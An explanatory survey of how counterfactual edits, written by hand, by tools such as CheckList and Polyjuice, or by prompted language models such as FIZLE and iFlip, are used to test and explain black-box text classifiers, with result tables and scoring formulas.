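# Using Large Language Models to Generate Test Cases and Explanations for Black-Box NLP Models

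## How can an NLP model be tested and explained from the outside?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with programs for handling human language. Many of these programs are classifiers, which assign a label to a text, such as "spam" for an email or "sport" for a news story. People who depend on a classifier usually want to know how often it is wrong and why it gave a particular answer. They can rarely find out by looking inside it. A company that sells a classifier as an online service shows its customers only the output, and even an openly published model consists of numbers that nobody can read as reasons.

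A tester can give a black-box model inputs and observe its outputs, but cannot inspect its internals. The model being tested or explained is called the target model, or the target. The only way to experiment on a black-box target is to change the text and see what happens to the label. At first, people wrote the changed texts by hand or built special tools to produce them. More recently, researchers have used large language models, which are general-purpose systems that follow written instructions. A language model used this way is called the generator.

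Suppose the target is a sentiment classifier, which labels reviews as positive or negative, and it labels "This movie is great" as positive. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) gives two variants of that sentence, "This movie is brilliant" and "This movie is boring". A sound target should keep its answer for the first and change it for the second. In 2019, some commercial products failed even on sentences this short.

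### Why a high test score can mislead

The standard way to test a classifier is to set aside some labelled texts before training and then count how many of them the model labels correctly. But these held-out texts come from the same source as the training texts, so any accidental pattern in the source appears in both. A model that has learned the pattern instead of the task can therefore still score well.

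Film reviews contain plenty of such accidents. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained simple linear classifiers on IMDb reviews and looked at which words carried the most weight. "Romantic" and "both" counted towards a positive label, "horror" and "minutes" towards a negative one. A horror film can be excellent, but treating "horror" as a negative word still improves accuracy on held-out reviews as long as they also rate horror films lower than romances.

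Fake-news detection provides a more extreme case. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular collection in which the genuine articles all came from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles. A classifier given only each article's subject tag scored a perfect 1.000 on F1, which accounts for both false alarms and misses. Removing the obvious clues to the source lowered the scores only slightly, because the agency's house style remained. Verma further trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the cleaned articles. It scored 0.9993 on held-out articles but ranked claims from an independent collection barely better than chance. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports milder score inflation for classifiers that detect malicious prompts.

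Even when the data are sound, a single average can hide a specific weakness. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested a sentiment classifier built on BERT, an early language model that researchers adapt to particular tasks. The classifier was right on 91.5% of the held-out sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of short sentences written to isolate one form of negation, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

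Another difficulty is that a model trained on much of the internet may have already seen the held-out texts. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, shows that an evaluator who looks only at such a model's outputs on the test set can evaluate it accurately if and only if a small number of recurring inputs make up nearly all of the traffic. In Talwar's example, users of a transit agency's chatbot often ask "How much is a monthly pass?", so the answer matters however often the question appeared in training. Whole film reviews hardly ever repeat, so they do not meet this condition. Talwar also proves that an evaluator who can query the model on additional inputs can do better for some kinds of task. This supports writing new test texts, although the proofs cover well-behaved mathematical functions and do not directly apply to reviews.

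### One edit, two questions

A counterfactual is a version of a text edited as little as possible to change its label or a stated property. For example, "This movie is boring" is a counterfactual of "This movie is great". The edit should be small because if the whole text changes and the model's output changes too, nobody can tell which words mattered.

The purpose of an edit determines what a person has to know about the edited text. Explaining the target model's answer requires only the model's new prediction, so nobody has to decide what the right label is. If the output changes from positive to negative when "boring" replaces "great", the word mattered. If the output stays positive, the answer evidently depended on something else.

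To judge whether the new output is correct, a tester also needs the correct label for the edited text, which a person or a system must supply. Any reader can label "This movie is boring", but readers may disagree about a long review in which one paragraph has become negative. A wrong label makes a sound target model look faulty or lets a faulty one pass.

Close variants become more useful in groups. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed the contrast set, a small group of close variants of one text that tests the target near the point where the correct label changes. Let *x* be the original text, *d* a measure of distance between texts and *ε* a small number. The texts *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε*, each paired with its correct label *y′*, make up the local decision boundary around *x*. A contrast set *C*(*x*) is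 any sample from this boundary, typically one in which *y′* differs from the label of *x*. The target is consistent on the set only if it labels every member correctly. In practice, Gardner and colleagues left *d* undefined and relied on experts to judge which changes were small.

They work around single texts because datasets have systematic gaps. One well-known dataset covers natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In this dataset, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. This pattern reflects the habits of the people who wrote the pairs, and a model can exploit it. Nobody can fill every such gap, but it is feasible to fill those around a few hundred test texts.

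Contrast sets are easily confused with adversarial examples, but they work in almost the opposite way. An adversarial edit aims to change the target's output while the correct label stays the same, and it is usually written with one target in mind. Gardner and colleagues wanted people to write the edits without a model involved, so that the tests would not be biased towards one model's quirks. They also point out that failure on a contrast set shows that the target is wrong near *x*, but success does not show that it is right there, because other variants remain untested.

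### Edits written by hand

People wrote the first large collections of counterfactuals. Kaushik and colleagues hired crowd workers to rewrite IMDb reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers swapped adjectives or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Others put scare quotes around "deep" and "realistic" to make praise sarcastic, or wrote that the world of Atlantis "is supposed to be fantastic". When two workers edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 25%, which suggests that a text has many valid counterfactuals.

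The rewritten reviews exposed the shortcuts. A linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews was right on 80% of the originals but only 51% of the rewrites, about the same as guessing. A BERT classifier trained on the same reviews fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. But each rewrite took about five minutes and cost $0.65, and the whole study, which also covered natural language inference, cost $10,778. *AutoCAD* (2022) also warns that rewriting by hand can add new shortcuts to the data if people all edit in similar ways.

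Gardner and colleagues preferred to have experts write the test examples, ideally the researchers who had built the dataset and knew what it was supposed to measure. For most of their ten datasets, an expert needed one to three minutes per example, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand, though sentences for grammatical parsing took about 15 minutes each. The resulting tests were hard for models but not for people. On IMDb, BERT's accuracy fell by almost ten points, while human readers did about as well as before. Gardner and colleagues advised against automating edits that change the label. They argued that a program that can reliably make such edits would in most cases already have to be able to do the task.

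### Templates, masked words and trained generators

CheckList, a tool that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, is based on the software engineering practice of testing a program's behaviour without reading its code. It gives the user a list of capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, names and the order of events, and three types of test to try on each.

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels. For negation, a user might write a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and let the software fill in every combination, from "I didn't love the food" onwards. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 76.4% of the sentences from that template.
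- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter. Replacing one place name with another in tweets to airlines altered the Google service's answer in 20.8% of cases.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the output a known way, or at least not the opposite way. After the addition of phrases such as "You are lame", the same service's output became noticeably more positive 34.6% of the time.

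Invariance and directional tests do not need labelled text, because they compare the target model's outputs before and after an edit to the input. They work only if the edit does what its designer assumed. This is usually a safe assumption for edits that swap a place name or add a fixed insult.

A person still has to write the templates and think of words to fill them. CheckList helps with the words: it uses RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that predicts missing words, to suggest candidates for a blank. For "I really … the flight", the suggestions include "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", which the user sorts into positive and negative.

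Ribeiro and colleagues ran a small user study in which 18 people with NLP experience, split into three equal groups, spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. A bug counted if the participant rated its severity at least 3 out of 5, and the figures are averages per person.

| What the group received | Tests written | Sentences or pairs per test | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
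| No guidance | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List, templates and word suggestions | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list. Adding templates multiplied the number of test cases about fortyfold but raised the average number of bugs found by less than one, well within the spread between participants. With six people in a group, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that testers mainly lacked ideas about what to test. Experienced teams ran short of ideas too. Customers had used and tested a commercial Microsoft sentiment model at length, yet the team behind it found many previously unknown bugs in a session of about five hours.

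The 2019 failure rates are out of date, but the approach still finds faults. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applied similar edits to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both were 86 to 94% accurate on the original sentiment texts but failed some of the edited ones. Models also still struggle with negation outside sentiment analysis. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed their original answer in only 28.9 to 62.6% of cases after the prompt was negated.

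Masked-word replacement needs no template. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) presents an adversarial method that needs only the target's output probabilities. It ranks the words by importance, deleting each in turn and measuring how far the probability of the correct label falls. Starting with the most important word, it masks the word, has BERT propose up to 50 replacements, and tries them on the target until the label changes or no words are left. However, a replacement can fit the sentence and still reverse its meaning. In the paper's own example, "the food was good", BERT may well propose "bad" for "good", and a change of label would then not be an error.

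Garg and Ramakrishnan therefore discard candidates that a separate program scores as too far from the original in meaning, but this filter misses some changes in meaning. On three sentiment datasets, human readers chose the original label for 90 to 96% of the unaltered texts but only about 85% of those with replaced words, so some of the target model's apparent errors were probably not errors.

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, came closest to a general-purpose generator. They trained GPT-2, an early text-generating model, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, grouped by eight codes for the type of edit, including negation, insertion, deletion and change of quantity. The user supplies a sentence and can also specify a code and the place to edit. Given "It is great for kids", Polyjuice produces "It is not great for kids", "It is great for no one" and "It is scary for kids".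 Human editors tend to think of the first of these but miss the second.

Wu and colleagues used these edits for both testing and explanation, which had different requirements. For testing, crowd workers had to label every edit, because Polyjuice has no information about the task. Between 40 and 63% of the edits, depending on the task, left the correct label unchanged, and Wu and colleagues dropped those from their contrast sets. Even with labelling, an edit for natural language inference took about 36 seconds of human time, including quality checks, compared with roughly two minutes to write one by hand.

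Explaining a model's behavior this way required no labels. One target model judged two questions about helping a friend with depression to be duplicates, with 98.2% confidence. Changing "friend" to "woman" in one of them reversed the answer, although a standard method for scoring the importance of words had given "friend" little weight. The reversal may not be a mistake, since the two questions arguably do differ, but it helps explain the model's behavior either way. When 13 graduate students tried to predict the model's output on surprising edits like this one, they were wrong 45% of the time, even after seeing the importance scores and trying edits of their own.

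Polyjuice is limited by its training data. Its eight codes are fixed in advance, and Wu and colleagues concede that it lacks the domain knowledge to find the edits that matter most for a given task. *TIGTEC* (2023) argues that the method cannot extend to every classification problem, because for many of them nobody has collected counterfactual pairs to train on.

Suppose a city begins sorting residents' messages into categories that it drew up last month. No one has written templates for those categories or collected pairs of messages that straddle them, and the only experts are the few officials who invented the scheme. Bhattacharjee and colleagues start from this sort of situation. They propose having an instruction-following language model write the edits zero-shot, with no examples in the prompt and no extra training. Gardner and colleagues had thought automation impractical because the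 program would already need to be able to do the task, but by 2024 some models could do many tasks from a description.

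## How does a language model write counterfactuals without training data?

*Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2023) gave an off-the-shelf language model a text and the target classifier's label for it, then used three prompts to get the model to edit the text. Later papers, such as *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), call this pipeline FLARE. The same group's 2024 successor, FIZLE, uses only one or two prompts.

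### From three prompts to one

In the first FLARE prompt, the researchers tell the generator that a trained black-box classifier has correctly given the text a certain label. They ask it to list the "latent features" behind the label, which are unstated qualities of the text such as tone or ambiguity. In the second prompt, they ask which words in the text go with those features. In the third, they ask for a new version that edits as few of those words as possible to change the label. The new version may differ in meaning, but it has to make sense. For "This movie is great", the three replies could be "positive tone", "great" and "This movie is boring".

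A program then passes the edited text to the target model and records whether the label changes. The generator makes one attempt per text and does not receive the result.

FIZLE leaves out the latent features. In its guided version, the generator first lists the words that supposedly caused the label and then edits as few of them as it can. In the naive version, the generator makes a minimal edit from a single prompt. The prompts in both versions specify the new label, whereas FLARE's prompts specify only that the label should change. This matters when there are more than two labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspected that FLARE's results were weaker on a four-topic news dataset partly because the generator had too many options.

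The extra steps seemed worthwhile in the 2023 experiments. GPT-3.5 changed the target's answer on 86.4% of film reviews with all three prompts, 78.5% without the latent features, and 59.2% with the editing prompt alone. But for text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, removing both steps lowered the rate only from 97.2% to 95.4%, a difference of four or five reviews in the sample of 250.

This comparison covered film reviews only. The FIZLE paper reports the same two figures for GPT-3.5 on film reviews with its guided and naive prompts, so the two papers probably share those runs. It also includes results for natural language inference, where GPT-3.5 rewrote sentence pairs and changed the target model's answer 34.1% of the time with three prompts, 32.5% with two and 56.4% with one. The FIZLE prompts also name the new label, so the number of steps is not the only difference. Still, asking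 for reasons first helped on film reviews but not on this task.

### Measuring an edit

Bhattacharjee and colleagues use one number to measure whether the edits change the target's answer and two to measure how close they stay to the original texts. Let *f* be the target, *xᵢ* the original text, *xᵢ′* the edited text and *n* the number of texts. The label flip score is

LFS = 100 × (1/*n*) Σ 1[*f*(*xᵢ*) ≠ *f*(*xᵢ′*)]

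where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Any change of label counts. If the prompt asks for a sports story to become a business story and the target then labels it "world", the edit still scores.

For closeness in meaning, they use a program called the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers, or embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Writing Enc for this program, the similarity score is the average inner product of the two lists:

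similarity = (1/*n*) Σ Enc(*xᵢ*) · Enc(*xᵢ′*)

Nearly identical texts score close to 1.

The other measure of closeness is the normalised edit distance. The Levenshtein distance, lev, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text makes short and long texts comparable:

edit distance = (1/*n*) Σ lev(*xᵢ*, *xᵢ′*) / max(|*xᵢ*|, |*xᵢ′*|)

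Changing "This movie is great" to "This movie is boring" takes 5 edits. "g" becomes "b", "o" is inserted, "r" stays, and "e", "a" and "t" become "i", "n" and "g". The longer sentence has 20 characters including spaces, so the distance is 5/20, or 0.25.

Changing "great" to "brilliant" takes 6 character edits, and dividing by the 23 characters in the longer sentence gives an edit distance of 0.26. The two changes are about equally small, but one reverses the verdict and the other keeps it. Edit distance measures only how much of the text has changed, so we also need the flip score.

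Another reason to read the closeness scores alongside the flip score is that they average over all edits, including failed ones. A generator that returned every text unchanged would have perfect closeness and a flip score of zero. When two generators have very different flip scores, the one with higher similarity may have scored higher only because it changed the texts less.

### How often the edits worked

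The FIZLE experiment used DistilBERT classifiers as targets, one for each of three datasets: the IMDB film reviews, AG News and SNLI. AG News contains short news articles on four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. SNLI contains sentence pairs for natural language inference. The experiment used seven generators, four from OpenAI and three from Meta's Llama family. The number before "B" in a Llama model's name gives its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, in billions.

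Each cell below gives the label flip score in per cent, followed by the similarity score.

| Generator | IMDB, guided | IMDB, naive | AG News, guided | AG News, naive | SNLI, guided | SNLI, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.5 / 0.91 | 59.2 / 0.88 | 30.6 / 0.95 | 49.0 / 0.91 | 32.5 / 0.89 | 56.4 / 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 97.2 / 0.89 | 99.6 / 0.87 | 82.4 / 0.65 | 84.4 / 0.65 | 73.6 / 0.88 | 78.0 / 0.88 |
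| GPT-4o | 93.6 / 0.85 | 99.6 / 0.72 | 62.5 / 0.74 | 90.1 / 0.41 | 66.6 / 0.92 | 79.4 / 0.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.6 / 0.82 | 100.0 / 0.63 | 66.3 / 0.76 | 66.6 / 0.59 | 47.1 / 0.81 | 51.4 / 0.83 |
| Llama 2 7B | 76.6 / 0.66 | 64.7 / 0.59 | 51.1 / 0.77 | 35.3 / 0.70 | 36.8 / 0.74 | 58.3 / 0.62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 51.1 / 0.70 | 66.7 / 0.52 | 51.7 / 0.77 | 37.6 / 0.58 | 50.2 / 0.67 | 60.0 / 0.55 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0 / 0.80 | 97.3 / 0.71 | 47.5 / 0.73 | 75.4 / 0.71 | 44.9 / 0.81 | 61.6 / 0.71 |

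The highest flip scores belong to GPT-4o-mini on IMDB and GPT-4o on AG News, both with the naive prompt. (The paper's discussion gives these two the other way round.)

The naive prompt flipped more of the target model's answers than the guided one in 17 of the 21 comparisons. The guided prompt kept the text closer in meaning in 17 as well, though not the same 17. So listing the words first, as the guided prompt does, mostly makes the generator edit less.

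The counterfactuals with the highest flip score are not necessarily the best explanations, because a reader can learn something from small edits but not from a rewrite of more than half the review. On IMDB, GPT-4o-mini with the naive prompt changed the target model's answer on every review, but at a similarity of 0.63 and an edit distance of 0.64. GPT-4 with the guided prompt flipped 97.2% of the answers at a similarity of 0.89 and an edit distance of 0.14, or roughly one character in seven.

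The trade-off is steeper for some tasks than for others. The sentiment of a review can depend on a few adjectives, but most of the nouns in a news story relate to its topic. One AG News item in the sports category reports that British athletics chiefs have appointed a psychologist to produce medal winners at the Beijing Olympics. To make it a business story, a generator has to replace the athletics, the medals and the Olympics, which leaves little of the original. GPT-4o with the naive prompt flipped 90.1% of AG News articles, but similarity fell to 0.41.

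The three older tools used for comparison also had trade-offs. Polyjuice flipped 96.9% of IMDB answers, but with a similarity of 0.25, its output had little to do with the original reviews. BAE flipped 79.6% at a similarity of 0.99, higher than any language model's, but it makes repeated attempts on each text, while the language models had only one. CheckList flipped no more than 3% on any dataset, though its makers designed it for writing tests, not for reversing the label of a given text.

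### Why the scores on SNLI were low

On SNLI, the best language model reached 79.4%, against 95.8% for Polyjuice, which had a lower similarity of 0.74. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took this as further evidence that language models struggled with inference and reasoning. That is a reasonable guess about models from 2022 to 2024, and SNLI edits are certainly harder to write. In one successful example from a later paper, the first sentence is "A man in gray on a rocky cliff, overlooking the mountains", and the second says that a man can see mountains from where he stands. The generator changed "mountains" to "ocean" in the first sentence so that the second no longer followed, which required it to account for both sentences. It also made an unnecessary change from "gray" to "black".

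But a low flip score can also result from how the target model responds. If an edit changes the relation between the sentences but the target's answer stays the same, the edit is still counted as a failure by the generator. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) reports results for the naive FIZLE prompt with three newer open models, using the same edits on two targets, BERT and RoBERTa. When LLaMA3.3-70B edited the first sentence of an SNLI pair, BERT changed its answer 40.2% of the time and RoBERTa 75.9%. When it edited the second sentence, the figures were 53.4% and 82.1%. The other two generators showed the same pattern. Since both targets received identical texts, the difference must come from the targets.

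Human readers also saw more label changes than the classifiers did. For *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues had 90 people label edits that five generators had written with FIZLE and FLARE. Based on the readers' labels, the true-label flip rate on SNLI (the share of edits that change the correct label) was 100% for every generator, while a BERT classifier gave a new label to only about two thirds of the FIZLE edits. The 100% rate should be treated with some caution because it is based on 45 texts per generator and method, and readers across the study agreed only moderately. Even so, it is consistent with the comparison of BERT and RoBERTa, and the SNLI edits were probably better than their flip scores suggested.

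### Newer models were not always better generators

Companies often update their language models and withdraw old versions, so a result from one version may not hold for the next. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared four OpenAI models in order of release: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On SNLI with the naive prompt, the flip score rose from 56.4% for GPT-3.5 to 78.0% for GPT-4 and 79.4% for GPT-4o, while similarity stayed around 0.9. On AG News, the flip score for the same three models rose from 49.0% to 84.4% and then 90.1%, but similarity dropped from 0.91 to 0.65 and then 0.41, which means that much of the apparent progress came from heavier editing.

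GPT-3.5 did worse on IMDB than its predecessor, text-davinci-003. With a single editing prompt, it flipped 59.2% of answers, compared with 95.4% for the older model. Anyone who had built a testing routine on text-davinci-003 would have had to check it again after switching. GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper version of GPT-4o, flipped only 51.4% of SNLI answers, well below GPT-4's rate.

### What the generator knows about the target

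The generator has to explain why the classifier chose its label, but that label is the only information about the classifier in the prompts. The generator can only work out why a human reader would choose the label. This explanation will match the classifier's reason if the classifier has learned to do the task roughly as people do, but the generator cannot detect when the classifier relies on a coincidental pattern in its training data.

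The latent features in the 2023 paper illustrate the problem. One SNLI pair describes an old man with a package posing in front of an advertisement, followed by "A man poses in front of an ad". GPT-4 explained the target classifier's label with "subject consistency", "action consistency", "object consistency" and "location consistency". For a pair about teenage girls talking next to lockers, it gave the first three again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues considered such features informative. The features fairly describe what it means for one sentence to follow from another, but they would fit almost any pair with that label and any classifier that labeled the pair correctly.

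*FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) applied FIZLE's word-listing step to AG News with Llama3-8B as the generator, and for 64.5% of the articles, at least one listed word did not occur in the article. It then replaced the list with words that had weighed heavily in a BERT classifier's predictions. This raised the flip score in most cases, but not by much on AG News, where Llama3-8B's score went from 93.5% to between 93.5% and 98.0%, depending on how the weights were calculated. In these experiments the generator, not BERT, judged whether the label had changed. The words that influenced BERT may not be the ones that influence another target model.

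In the FLARE and FIZLE experiments, the generator explained only texts that the target had classified correctly. This makes its task easier, because the reason for a correct label is usually in the text. It also excludes the errors, which are the cases where a developer most needs an explanation. If a classifier labels an enthusiastic review as negative, an ordinary reading of the review won't show why.

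Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, tested what happens when the target model does not classify text as people do. They trained a simple classifier on IMDB reviews with the labels swapped, so it called good reviews negative and bad ones positive. It classified 17% of normally labelled reviews correctly. An edit that makes a review sound more favourable to a human reader would push this classifier towards "negative". The prompts included one worked example with the classifier's own labels and a list of the words that most influenced its prediction, which is more information than FIZLE provides.

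The generators mostly failed to adapt to the reversed classifier. Compared with an accurate classifier, the flip rate fell by 81 points to 16% for Llama-2, by 70 points to 28% for Llama-3.1, and by 61 points to 38% for GPT-4o-mini. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models relied on prior knowledge of film reviews rather than on the classifier itself. The reversed classifier is an artificial stand-in for the individual wrong decisions of an ordinary classifier. The result suggests that a high flip rate on correctly classified texts is weak evidence of how well the method would work on misclassified ones.

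### Letting the target check the edits

The reversed classifier was much less of an obstacle when its outputs were used to choose the edit. In a second method, Nguyen and colleagues had the generator write five candidates for each review, ran them through the classifier, and kept the one that got the wanted label with the fewest word edits. If no candidate got that label, they kept the one closest to the original review. On the reversed classifier, this method still reached 76% with Llama-3.1 and 79% with GPT-4o-mini. The generators may have been no better at predicting the classifier's labels, but their five attempts often included at least one edit that worked.

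The effect was largest on SNLI, with ten candidates and an ordinary BERT target. Llama-3.1's flip rate rose from 45% to 84%, and its average edit shrank from 5.3 words to 3.7. Having several edits to choose from thus eases the trade-off between flipping the label and staying close to the original. Listing the target's important words in the prompt lowered the flip rate to 40%. Choosing among candidates requires only the target's labels, so it works on a black-box model. The list of important words came from calculations inside the classifier, which a black-box target does not permit.

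A single attempt remains unreliable even with more recent generators. McAleese and Keane (2024) found in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* that language models wrote natural-sounding edits that often left a BERT classifier's answer unchanged. In the *iFlip* experiments, the naive FIZLE prompt flipped between 58.5 and 92.4% of BERT's answers on IMDB, depending on the generator, but only 16.4 to 41.6% on AG News. The lowest figure came from Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model whose edited articles stayed very close to the originals, with a similarity score of 0.86. GPT-3.5 had also tended to make small edits two years earlier.

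Larger models do better on some tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models, ranging from 1 to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and natural language inference. Each model had to edit the text to change its own answer. Doubling model size was associated with a gain of about 12 points in the flip rate. As in FIZLE, prompts that asked for the important words first produced edits closer to the original text but fewer flips, even though the model was now listing reasons for its own answer. The larger model did not always flip more answers, however. In the *FitCF* tests on AG News, where each generator judged its own edits, Qwen2.5-72B flipped 21.5% under FIZLE, while the far smaller Llama3-8B flipped 93.5%.

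*iFlip* repeats the check in a loop. The generator writes an edit and the target labels it. If the target doesn't give the wanted label, the generator revises its edit, up to five times, usually with feedback. Wang and colleagues tried several kinds of feedback, including the target's confidence in its answer, a list of important words, and a written critique from the generator. The table shows the percentage of BERT's answers that changed with OLMo2-7B as the generator.

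| Method | IMDB | AG News | SNLI, first sentence edited | SNLI, second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, naive prompt, one attempt | 58.5 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 40.4 |
| Loop without feedback | 96.4 | 74.2 | 50.8 | 77.8 |
| Loop with randomly chosen words | 97.0 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 76.4 |
| Loop with important words (SHAP method) | 96.8 | 80.2 | 58.7 | 76.0 |
| Loop with the target's confidence | 96.4 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 82.6 |
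| Loop with a written critique | 98.4 | 73.5 | 63.8 | 77.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback generally helps, and it clearly does on the first sentence of SNLI pairs, but most of the improvement over FIZLE occurs without any feedback. Words picked at random did about as well as words that SHAP, a standard method, had identified as important. The most important factors seem to be that the generator can try again and that the target determines when it stops. When the researchers removed the stopping rule, the generator went on to spoil edits that had already worked.

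IMDB is a partial exception. OLMo2-7B averaged only 0.13 revisions per review on this dataset, so nearly all of its first drafts must have succeeded. The gain over FIZLE there came mainly from the first prompt, which suggests that a single attempt can do better than it did with the naive FIZLE prompt.

The loop did not remove the trade-off on news topics. With several kinds of feedback combined, Qwen3-32B and LLaMA3.3-70B both flipped 97.5% of AG News answers, but the similarity between their edits and the original texts was about 0.46. Closeness fell faster after the fourth revision, and Wang and colleagues suggest stopping at three or four when the edit has to stay faithful to the original. All these experiments used English. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) notes that researchers had applied counterfactual generation almost exclusively to English, and tests three language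 models on English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili.

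## Are the generated variants a fair test, and who checks their labels?

Testing a target model requires a correct label for every edited text. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had nobody to supply those labels when they used FIZLE to write tests. They asked the generator for edits that should leave the label unchanged, and reused each text's original label as the correct one.

### A harder text with the same label

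The prompt describes the generator as a "robustness checker" for a machine-learning algorithm. It provides the task, the text and its correct label, and instructs the generator to make the text more challenging with minimal changes that preserve the label. For "This movie is great", a suitable reply might be "This movie is great, whatever the critics say".

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided edits meant to change the label because, without human annotators, they could not easily confirm the change. For the same reason, they could not confirm that the edits they did use left the label unchanged.

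They measure the target's accuracy on the variants and also its consistency, the percentage of pairs in which it labels both the original and the variant correctly:

consistency = 100 × (1/*n*) Σ 1[*f*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ* and *f*(*xᵢ′*) = *yᵢ′*]

Here *yᵢ* is the correct label of the original and *yᵢ′* is the correct label of the variant. In this experiment, *yᵢ′* is a copy of *yᵢ*. The paper treats lower scores as a sign of a better test set because they mean the target got the variants wrong more often.

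Each cell below gives the accuracy of the DistilBERT target in per cent, followed by its consistency.

| Who wrote the variants | IMDB | SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original texts, accuracy only) | 93.4 | 86.3 | 94.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 / 85.2 | 57.4 / 53.5 | 93.4 / 92.1 |
| GPT-4 | 92.7 / 91.0 | 73.0 / 68.8 | 94.0 / 93.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.4 / 93.2 | 80.6 / 75.2 | 95.2 / 92.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0 / 91.0 | 74.3 / 68.9 | 93.8 / 92.0 |
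| Llama 2 7B | 87.3 / 83.7 | 63.9 / 57.9 | 92.9 / 91.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 84.8 / 82.2 | 48.6 / 43.2 | 93.5 / 92.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.8 / 88.0 | 72.8 / 67.5 | 93.6 / 92.0 |

For comparison, the same target model's accuracy on the 488 IMDB reviews that experts edited for the original contrast sets fell from 96.3% before the edits to 84.8% after them, with a consistency of 81.6%.

The two kinds of set test different abilities. The experts' edits typically reverse the label, so the target has to change its answer to pass, whereas on a FIZLE variant it has to keep its answer. A target whose answers never changed under small edits would pass the FIZLE variant of every review it already labelled correctly and fail the expert version of nearly all of them. FIZLE's variants are also called contrast sets, but they are closer to CheckList's invariance tests than to the experts' sets.

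### Hard tests or wrong labels?

GPT-4o's variants raised the target's accuracy on IMDB from 93.4% on the original reviews to 95.4%. The consistency score, which is the share of reviews the target got right in both versions, was 93.2%, so the edits caused new errors on only one or two reviews in a thousand. On another 2.2% of reviews, the target got the original wrong and the variant right. GPT-4o had apparently made some reviews clearer, although it was told to make them harder. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that the variants from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini may be too easy to be useful.

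On SNLI, the target model's accuracy fell with every generator, from 86.3% to 80.6% with GPT-4o and to 48.6% with Llama 2 13B. With Llama, the target model classified the original correctly but the variant incorrectly on 43% of the pairs.

By the paper's measure, Llama 2 13B wrote the most demanding tests on both IMDB and SNLI. But the same model strayed far from the original reviews in the explanation experiment, and its SNLI variants had a similarity of only 0.74. It seems more likely that it often changed the label by accident than that it was especially good at finding weaknesses.

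A variant can stay close to the original and still accidentally change the correct label. In natural language inference, swapping a single noun can turn an entailment into a contradiction. GPT-3.5's SNLI variants had a similarity of 0.91 to the originals, yet the target model's accuracy on them fell by 29 points.

No person labelled the variants, so a drop in accuracy may come from a weak target or from wrong labels, and the scores alone cannot show which. Gardner and colleagues controlled for this in the expert sets by answering at least 100 originals and their edited versions themselves, with nobody answering items they had written. Their accuracy on IMDB fell only from 94.3% to 93.9%, so bad labels could not explain the target's much larger drop.

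The control was less reassuring on Quoref, a reading test about who or what a phrase refers to. The model's score fell from 70.5 to 55.4, but the human score also fell, from 95.2 to 88.4. So some of the model's 15-point drop may be due to harder or noisier questions, even though experts wrote them.

### The arithmetic of a wrong label

Take a task with two labels. Let *a* be the target's true accuracy on the variants and *e* the share of variants whose label has changed without anyone noticing. The measured accuracy *m* is

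*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

In the first term, the target and the answer key are both right. In the second, both are wrong, and with only two labels they are wrong in the same way, so the target gets credit. If the target is right 95% of the time and 10% of the labels have changed,

*m* = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

The target appears to have lost nine points, although it has no new weakness.

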